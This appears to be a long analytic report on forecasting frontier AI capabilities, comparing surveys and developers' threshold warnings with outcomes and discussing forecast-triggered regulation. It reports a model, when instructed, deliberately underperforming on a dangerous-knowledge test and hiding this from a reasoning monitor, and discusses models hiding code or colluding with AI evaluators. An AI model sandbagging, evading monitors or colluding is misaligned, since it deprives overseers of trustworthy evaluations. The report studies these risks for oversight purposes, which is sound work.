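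This is a good record for a year in which most scores rose a great deal. The forecasts were close on research and mathematics, too high on software bugs and too low on computer tasks. The largest error was on hacking, the most dangerous of the five skills. Based on the forecasters' stated reasons, Epoch AI suspects that many never extended the existing trend, and that some expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores. Extending the trend would not have been enough by itself, since the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 was 66% at best.

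Respondents who expected very advanced AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Doing well one year also didn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the next. Cotra, who came third, soon thought her forecasts for 2026 were too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three happened. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge by, but they required forecasters to predict both what the models could do and how OpenAI would classify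 them. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now also surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which began with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

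In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast the longest 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

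The forecasts now look much too low. In November, Faisal reported a 50% horizon of about a working week. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and if that ratio still held, the 80% horizon in November was around seven hours, twice the forecast. This estimate is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. The median expert had expected models to reach eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, so the superforecasters were probably closer this time.

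In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems each with a $1 million reward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

Some of the low estimates came from how people read the question. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the doubters thought this made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others considered only the mathematics, so two people with the same view of AI could have answered 2% and 20%.

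In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

### Google DeepMind's commissioned forecasts

Few surveys cover tests designed to measure danger. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) is an exception. The researchers tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading and sustaining themselves without human help, and reasoning about themselves, then commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would first get high scores. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

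Commissioning the forecast along with the test is good practice, because the test defines what counts as success. But a high score on another benchmark, such as Cybench, does not settle a forecast about DeepMind's own hacking tasks. Judging the accuracy of these forecasts requires someone to keep running the original tasks on new models, with comparable elicitation. The later forecast dates have also not yet arrived.

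### From a test score to harm

Forecasters can expect AI to reach a test score later than it does and still be right about the harm that follows. The biology study included forecasts of harm, though nobody can check them yet. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team by early 2026. The experts also expected safeguards to lower the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

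A laboratory trial has tested one step between the score and the harm. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would complete all three tasks, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

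| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People overestimated how much AI would help in this trial. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions. Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The models tested are also now well over a year old. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

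Models learned to answer virologists' questions years earlier than forecasters expected, but they helped beginners in the lab less than forecasters expected. Both results can be true because a beginner also has to do the work by hand. A regulator who corrected only the first error, by moving every forecast date earlier, would have made the second error worse.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt conditional forecasts, which state how likely something is if something else happens first. The earlier study implied that the risk for 2028 should rise about fivefold once a model matched the virologists. A model had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet the median forecast for a similar disaster was still 0.3%, and the forecasters lowered it to 0.2% after learning the trial's results. The two studies had mostly different kinds of respondents, in different proportions,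 and defined the disaster slightly differently, but a fivefold increase should still be visible. Perhaps people treat a test as important while it is hypothetical and find reasons to discount it once a model has passed.

Real-world effects sometimes exceed expectations. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. There is even less evidence on hacking than on biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

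### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

The economist Abaluck (2026) argues in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that regulators should act on forecasts of harm. He objects to if-then commitments because a company may discover a capability too late or measure the wrong one.

Under his plan, a government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems, called evaluators, from frontier models. The evaluators could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes at every leading developer. Each would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued as planned. If the estimate passed a set level, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing frontier development while human auditors investigated. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming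 had stayed low for a fixed period.

Each forecast has to specify a condition, an outcome, a deadline, a place and the model's part in causing the outcome. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The evaluators estimate the chance that an AI-assisted incident would then kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

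Developers would need authorisation for any training run or release above a certain forecast risk, so the scheme could work before a model exists. However, the worked example forecasts risk conditional on a release, so it would miss harm from someone who stole the model beforehand. A forecast conditional on starting the training run would be better for deciding whether to authorise training.

### What the evaluators could see

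Inside information should help evaluators forecast, because they would know the planned compute, the results of small trial runs and the scores of unreleased models. Outsiders lacked all of this when OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026. Todd found that company leaders made the closest forecasts, which also suggests that inside information helps, although the leaders may simply have been optimistic in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Abaluck would test this advantage first, by checking whether evaluators beat public forecasts of things like release dates and benchmark scores.

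Companies could object to a rival's model reading their code, for example if an evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude examined OpenAI's. Abaluck proposes running the evaluators on isolated computers that release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. This seems feasible, but the programme would hold the secrets of every leading developer and would need security at least as good as theirs. Published probabilities can also reveal secrets, because if one company's figure doubled overnight, its rivals would guess that it had found something. The closest existing arrangement, Anthropic's embedded evaluators, is voluntary and uses people rather than AI models.

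### Calibration on events that have never happened

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In June, Abaluck judged that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but still less accurate than superforecasters. He wanted superforecasters to supplement the models until the models caught up.

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as skilled humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute behind the ForecastBench test found in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' lead was tiny and not statistically significant, though four of them beat every individual bot.

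Almost no record can show whether forecasts of catastrophes are right. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly risk of a terrible epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of no such epidemic in 20 years is 94% if the first is right and 74% if the second is right. After 20 years without one, a regulator would still have only weak evidence about which evaluator to trust.

Abaluck therefore proposes to check the evaluators on related events that happen more often, such as smaller security incidents. This is the right thing to try, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. In the laboratory trial, the most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That gap is small given how widely individuals disagreed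 on the question.

The forecasts are also conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as its first open problem whether AI forecasters' success carries over to conditional questions. Using such forecasts to trigger regulation makes them harder to check. If a forecast of disaster after release leads the regulator to block the release, the condition never comes true and nobody can score the forecast. Only the reassuring forecasts would be tested, so an evaluator that constantly raised false alarms could look faultless.

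### Manipulation

A company that faces a pause has a reason to make its records look harmless. Its staff could discuss alarming results aloud and leave them out of their notes. Abaluck proposes audits to check that the records are complete, with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. These penalties would do more to deter staff from hiding results than from wording them carefully, and staff would soon learn which phrases raise the forecast.

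The models under evaluation might also hide code or collude with the evaluators. Abaluck admits that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code. To guard against collusion, he would use evaluators built from several developers' models, keep the evaluators' identities secret from the companies, and trigger an alert if an evaluator communicated with a model it was judging.

Only a few companies make frontier models, so a regulator that wants more varied evaluators will soon have to use weaker ones. In Wilson's results, the team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Those teams were not built to resist collusion, but a regulator that added weak evaluators for safety could lose a similar amount of accuracy.

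### Who sets the trigger

Abaluck would have the government or its contractor run the programme, because companies have too little incentive to reduce risks that fall mostly on other people. He does not specify what level of risk should trigger action. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but accepts that a much smaller risk could justify a shutdown.

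Almost everyone would agree about a 10% risk, but the difficult cases involve much lower probabilities, on which forecasters disagree widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. With a trigger of 0.5%, whoever chose the forecasters would in effect decide whether the trigger was met.

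Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. Three independent disasters with a 1% chance each would then count as 1%, although the chance of at least one is almost 3%. A company could also add new risks without raising the headline figure, as long as none exceeded the largest existing one.

One way to choose a limit is to compare the expected harm with the losses from a pause. If the biology study's estimates are right, the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, which means 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and more if the epidemic is larger. How much delay to accept to prevent those deaths is a political choice, which a legislature could make before any particular company's model is at stake. The legislature should not leave that choice to the agency that runs the evaluators, because the agency could then avoid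 an unwelcome pause by adjusting either the forecast or the limit.

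## Developers' own warnings and what their models then did

Developers know things about their next models that outside forecasters don't. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each warned publicly that a coming model might reach one of their capability thresholds, and enough time has passed to compare most of those warnings with what happened.

In the table, lead time is the time from the public warning to the day the company first treated a model as having reached the threshold. The last column gives the stage at which the company probably learned of the ability. Companies rarely publish training dates, so several of these entries are inferred from release dates.

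| Developer and threshold | Warning | Finding | Lead time | Safeguards at the finding | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (weapons) | February 2025: "substantial probability" that the next model would need it | 22 May 2025: applied to Claude Opus 4 | About three months | Ready | Probably found during development |
| Google DeepMind, critical level in hacking | First half of 2025: possible within a few months | Gemini 3 Pro still below it in November 2025 | No crossing by then | Response plan under way | Warning about future models, unfulfilled by then |
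| OpenAI, High in biology | 18 June 2025: "upcoming AI models will reach" it | 17 July 2025: ChatGPT Agent | 29 days | Ready, after use on earlier models | Probably found during development |
| OpenAI, High in hacking | 10 December 2025: planning "as though each new model could reach" it | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex | About eight weeks | Ready for misuse by customers, less so for internal tests | Probably found during development |
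| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | No dated public forecast known | April 2026 | None | Preview first; a safer version in June | Found during development or after |
| OpenAI, Critical in hacking | 7 August 2026: "cannot rule out" | 1 September 2026: Astra | 25 days | Not ready at the warning; judged sufficient by release | Found during development |

None of these is a clear case of a company predicting, before it trained a model, that the model would cross a threshold. The successful warnings came at most three months ahead. Training and testing a frontier model often takes longer than that, so the models were probably already in training. Some may have had their last round of post-training after the warning, in which case those warnings would be forecasts in a limited sense.

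### Two warnings about biology

Anthropic warned in the safety documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, the company's stricter protections against theft and misuse. It reached this conclusion after testing whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological and other weapons. Claude Opus 4 came out in May with those protections in place. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentions that Anthropic took these precautions because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold for ASL-3, but it had not shown that the model was.

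This forecast was fairly good. It concerned one model and one set of safeguards, and it gave a rough probability, although "substantial" could mean 30% or 80%. The safeguards were ready on release day, but Anthropic had relaxed the security standard eight days earlier, which made its target easier to meet.

In February 2025, OpenAI's safety document for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High level, but gave no date. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of the o3 model, also without giving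 a date.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, 29 days later. It treated the product as High, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A product launched in mid-July must have been nearly finished by mid-June, and OpenAI had said it tested for dangerous capabilities during training. The June warning was therefore probably based partly on results OpenAI already had. The February statement came almost five months before the launch, so it is more plausibly a forecast.

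OpenAI was better prepared than one might expect from the 29 days alone. It had already put early versions of its refusal training, automatic blocking, human review and account enforcement into products built on o3, which was still below the High threshold. Using the safeguards on a less dangerous model let staff fix problems in the review process before they depended on it. In the Axios interview, OpenAI's representative wanted "near perfection" from the systems that detect harmful requests.

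OpenAI classified its next models as its warning had predicted, but it is still unclear whether the warning was right about what they could do. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the High rating in biology as precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's indicative score on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies could change the conclusion. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work.

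### Planning "as though" every model were High

OpenAI's next warning was about hacking. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company expected this trend to continue, and was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High capability level.

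The odds of success rose 8.6-fold, from 0.37:1 in August to 3.2:1 in November. As a rough extrapolation from these two points, another increase of the same size would bring the odds to about 27:1 by February, or a score of 96%. Part of the rise may come from comparing a general model with one specialised for coding, so the true trend could be slower. Even so, anyone who saw these numbers should have expected the test to become nearly useless within months. By the time OpenAI evaluated Astra, it had retired its capture-the-flag test because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

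A score of 96% on the exercises would still not have settled whether a model was High. A High model must be able to develop working attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions, and the exercises are only indirect evidence of either ability. OpenAI also didn't say when it expected the first High model or what kind of model it would be, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*.

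On 23 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "soon" reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Altman surely knew about that model when he wrote, so his post was closer to an announcement than a prediction.

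The December statement is harder to judge because it describes a policy, which could not turn out to be false. OpenAI would still have been planning "as though" its models might reach High even if the next five had all stayed below it. The policy is sensible, since it removes the need to guess which model will cross first, but the statement shouldn't count as a successful forecast. It also claimed that scores would keep rising, which could have been wrong but was correct.

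The policy also prepared OpenAI better for misuse by customers than for dangers arising in its own tests. Most of the safeguards OpenAI described in December were meant to prevent such misuse, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test and involved no malicious customer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Not all of those safeguards were running during the internal test.

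Even for customers, OpenAI was able to improve its models' refusals a great deal after it had declared its safeguards good enough for High models. On a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model also rated High, refused 59%, while Astra refused 91.5%. These requests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the model's own refusals.

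### An alert without a crossing

In the first half of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's alert threshold for hacking, which was set below the dangerous level. The company warned that revised versions might reach the dangerous level within the next few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. In November 2025, the company wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had also passed the alert threshold but had not reached the dangerous level.

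This was at worst a false alarm with fairly minor consequences. The alert went off before any model crossed the real threshold, as intended. The company's statement was too vague to score as a forecast, because "possible" is compatible with either result. If the company had given a 70% chance of a crossing by November, its Brier score would have been 0.49, compared with 0.04 for a 20% chance.

OpenAI's High level can serve as a similar early warning for Critical. In hacking, OpenAI's first Critical model came about seven months after its first High one. In biology, the company still had not reached Critical nearly 14 months after its first High model. A safeguard that takes nine months to build, started at the first High model, would have been ready in time in biology but late in hacking.

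### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the model was a large step up in hacking ability. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

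An outsider extrapolating the trend would have expected less capable models. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, using the same kind of time horizon as METR. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over the five months from November to April, the first rate implies growth of 54% and the second 109%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Since two companies' models beat the trend within weeks of each other, this was probably not just a lucky result for one model. AISI did not yet know whether it was a lasting acceleration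 or a single jump.

How surprising the result was depends on the measure. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. That was a solid improvement, while the rate of completed attacks jumped from zero to 30%. The average gave better early warning, but it could not show how many steps a model needed to average before it would sometimes finish.

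Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. AISI's February estimate of the trend limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas Mythos Preview had up to 100 million in the network simulation and was still improving at that limit. A forecast based on the smaller limit would be a poor guide to what an attacker using the larger one could do.

None of this shows what Anthropic expected, and its staff may have foreseen much more than AISI could. If they made a forecast, its date and accuracy would be useful to know. Anthropic did at least respond before wide release. Axios reports that the company released a safer version of Mythos in June, and that an executive there called the approach "deliberately more conservative".

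The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and no one was trying to stop the attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It concluded that its tests were becoming too easy and began building harder ones.

### How OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical

The Astra case has the most complete public timeline of any in the record.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
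|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in; around this time it pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 2 August | OpenAI reports that Astra has solved ten long-running mathematical problems |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level in hacking |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large run that it had paused |
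| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

By early August, OpenAI was already using Astra internally, and the model was very capable. Each of its mathematical proofs had cost about $2,000 in tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). The hacking result came days later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to evaluations "over the past few days" and says the company reached its conclusion the previous night. OpenAI would probably have described the result differently if it had been expecting it for months.

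OpenAI had some reason to expect a stronger model. Its pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in 2026, and its models had been rated High in hacking since February. But OpenAI could not have known from either fact that this model would be Critical, and it has not published any estimate from before training of how likely that was. Even a 20% forecast might have justified building the isolated test environments earlier, because so much of the work on Astra later had to wait for them.

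The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to the August finding. OpenAI says it paused certain training to strengthen its training infrastructure. Axios reports that earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. The safeguards already under way on 7 August therefore resulted more from an accident than from a forecast. In response to the finding, OpenAI added a second, stricter set of restrictions for Astra itself.

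OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for their training environments. On 28 August it restarted the run it had held back longest, apparently the one it had described ten days earlier as its largest planned run. Holding these runs back deserves more attention than the pause, because it is the closest thing in the record to a developer preparing before training for what it expected a model to be able to do. The reasoning was that if the current model might be Critical, its successor probably would be too. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was indeed Critical.

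No law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the August finding before publishing it. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI based its September conclusion on automated tests and on work by its own experts. Astra got 100% on one automated test, a set of known software flaws, but it may have seen many of them in training. OpenAI therefore made a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

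The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI staff had Astra try to break into widely used, well-protected software in a laboratory, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra broke into the official release after another 12 hours. It also broke into an operating system within 12 hours.

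Outside testers were less definite. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI worded the threshold so loosely that someone could defensibly have predicted, from Irregular's results alone, that Astra would fall just short of it. That forecast would still count as wrong, because OpenAI's decision determines the outcome.

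OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. Its policy had not defined the safeguards for that level, so OpenAI apparently wrote much of the standard and judged that its safeguards met it during the same summer. That judgment may well have been right, but outsiders had very little time to examine the new standard.

### The UK institute's later check

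AISI published a more independent check on 1 December. Its new test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Earlier simulations deliberately included a weak route for a model to find, but this one did not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the test's design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

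| Model | OpenAI's rating in hacking | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results match OpenAI's ratings, separating the High model from the Critical models. They are also hard to attribute to luck. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11 of 11 runs, although this calculation excludes runs that did not finish. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said the results supported the Critical rating.

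The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, the network was small, and it had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In December 2025, OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that attacks relying on long periods of autonomous work would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. Because Zero Energy had no active defenders, it cannot show whether that is still true.

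AISI itself also failed to predict how soon models would solve the test. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In April, the best model took over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which routinely took over a hardened one. A regulator should not rely on a single difficult test to give warning for years, because even the people who build such tests can misjudge how soon models will solve them.

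When a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, other companies' models may soon have it too. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models would match GPT-6 Astra at hacking between January and April 2027. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and since it has narrowed, the earlier dates may be safer to plan for. This forecast is cruder than any a developer could make about its own model, but it gives dates that others can check.

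### Why the record probably flatters developers

Companies choose which warnings to publish, and they risk little by publishing one. A false alarm causes little embarrassment, and a warning that the next model may be dangerously capable also implies that it will be very capable, which may appeal to customers and investors. Undated warnings are especially safe, because "upcoming models will reach this level" will eventually come true as long as models keep improving.

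A warning can also make its own confirmation more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stricter levels to models that might not have crossed the threshold, which was easier because the safeguards already existed. A company with nothing prepared would have had to delay a product to take the same precaution, and might have looked harder for evidence that the model was below the threshold. This bias is good for safety, but it makes the warnings look more accurate than they were.

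The cases missing from the record are a bigger problem. A company that privately expected a model to stay below a threshold, and was wrong, doesn't have to publish its forecast. The record also omits any model that crossed a threshold without anybody noticing. It includes Mythos Preview and Astra because their results were too striking to miss, but it might not include a smaller surprise in a less closely tested area.

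Tests could also become worse at revealing such surprises. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not report Astra doing this without instruction, but concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if a model tried it. A reassuring test result would then be weak evidence that an earlier forecast of danger had been wrong.

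For these reasons, nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate from six cases. To make that possible, developers would have to record a forecast for every large training run, including the ones they expect to be uneventful. An entry might read, "60% chance that we treat this model as High in hacking by 1 March." After 20 or 30 entries, one could tell whether the company's probabilities were reliable.

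OpenAI has one outstanding warning that could be checked against what its later models do. In September 2026, it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches its Critical level in biology, meaning the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human help. The company held a workshop with 25 specialists and was drawing up possible safeguards. It gave no date or probability for reaching that level, but it published provisional scores on four tests that would suggest a model was getting close to it.

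Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. One test involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. There was no progress between the two models on this test, although they were very far apart in hacking. OpenAI expects to revise both the tests and the thresholds, so anyone forecasting the next model's results should save the September versions first.

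## Planning with a forecast that may be wrong

To plan for a dangerous capability, a developer or regulator needs to know how likely it is to arrive before the safeguards are ready, and how much harm that would do. They can plan without knowing exactly when it will arrive.

### From a growth rate to a starting date

In an invented example, the best model's time horizon on hacking tasks is 8 hours. Its developer must protect the weights against skilled thieves once the horizon reaches 64 hours, and the necessary security upgrade takes 12 months. The horizon must double three times to reach 64 hours, so the duty will apply after three times the doubling time.

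| Doubling time | Crossing | Upgrade started today | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | In 9 months | 3 months late | 3 months ago |
| 4 months | In 12 months | Just in time | Today |
| 7 months | In 21 months | 9 months early | In 9 months |

The spread is realistic, since estimates of METR's doubling time have ranged from about three months to more than six.

Suppose the developer gives the three rates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. If it starts today, it has a 30% chance of being late. Waiting three months would move the upgrade's finish to month 15 and raise that chance to 70%. The delay could still make sense if the developer learned the true rate in the meantime, but three months is probably too short to tell. By then the horizon should be 16 hours at the fastest rate and about 11 hours at the slowest, and METR's confidence range for a single model is often much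 wider than that gap.

The starting figure may be wrong too. If testers failed to elicit the model's full ability and its true horizon is already 16 hours, it is only two doublings from the 64-hour threshold. The trend would then cross that threshold in 6, 8 or 14 months, and an upgrade started today would be late in two of the three cases. Capability also rises in jumps as new models are released, so the first model above 64 hours may appear months before or after the smooth trend reaches that level.

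### When preparing is worth the cost

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing would avoid, and p the probability of the event. Someone who prepares pays C whatever happens, while someone who doesn't loses p × L on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when:

p > C / L

If the security upgrade costs $50 million and would avoid a loss of $1 billion, the developer should prepare once the probability of crossing exceeds 5%. The avoided loss, L, is an average over everything that might follow the crossing. For example, if a theft would do $10 billion of damage and the upgrade makes theft 10 percentage points less likely, L is $1 billion.

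The $50 million is the right cost for a false alarm only if the developer might never need the upgrade. If it will need the upgrade eventually, a false alarm just means spending the money early. Spending $50 million nine months early costs about $4 million in interest at 10% a year, which would lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.4%. The true cost is higher, because the staff could have been doing other work and some safeguards go out of date, but it is still much less than $50 million.

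The rule minimises the average loss, which may not be the right aim when a single miss could be disastrous. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example of daily warnings over a month for a hazard that strikes about once a month and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. The average loss is lowest with false alarms on 8% of safe days, but to keep losses down in the worst months, the forecaster should accept false alarms on 23% of safe days. With the forecasting skill assumed in the example, this would raise the share of events that get a warning from about 47% to 75%.

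The two aims diverge further for very rare events. Stephenson finds that, judged by average cost alone, warnings are worthwhile only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur. A regulator that considered only average cost would hardly ever warn of a catastrophe.

### When nobody agrees on the loss

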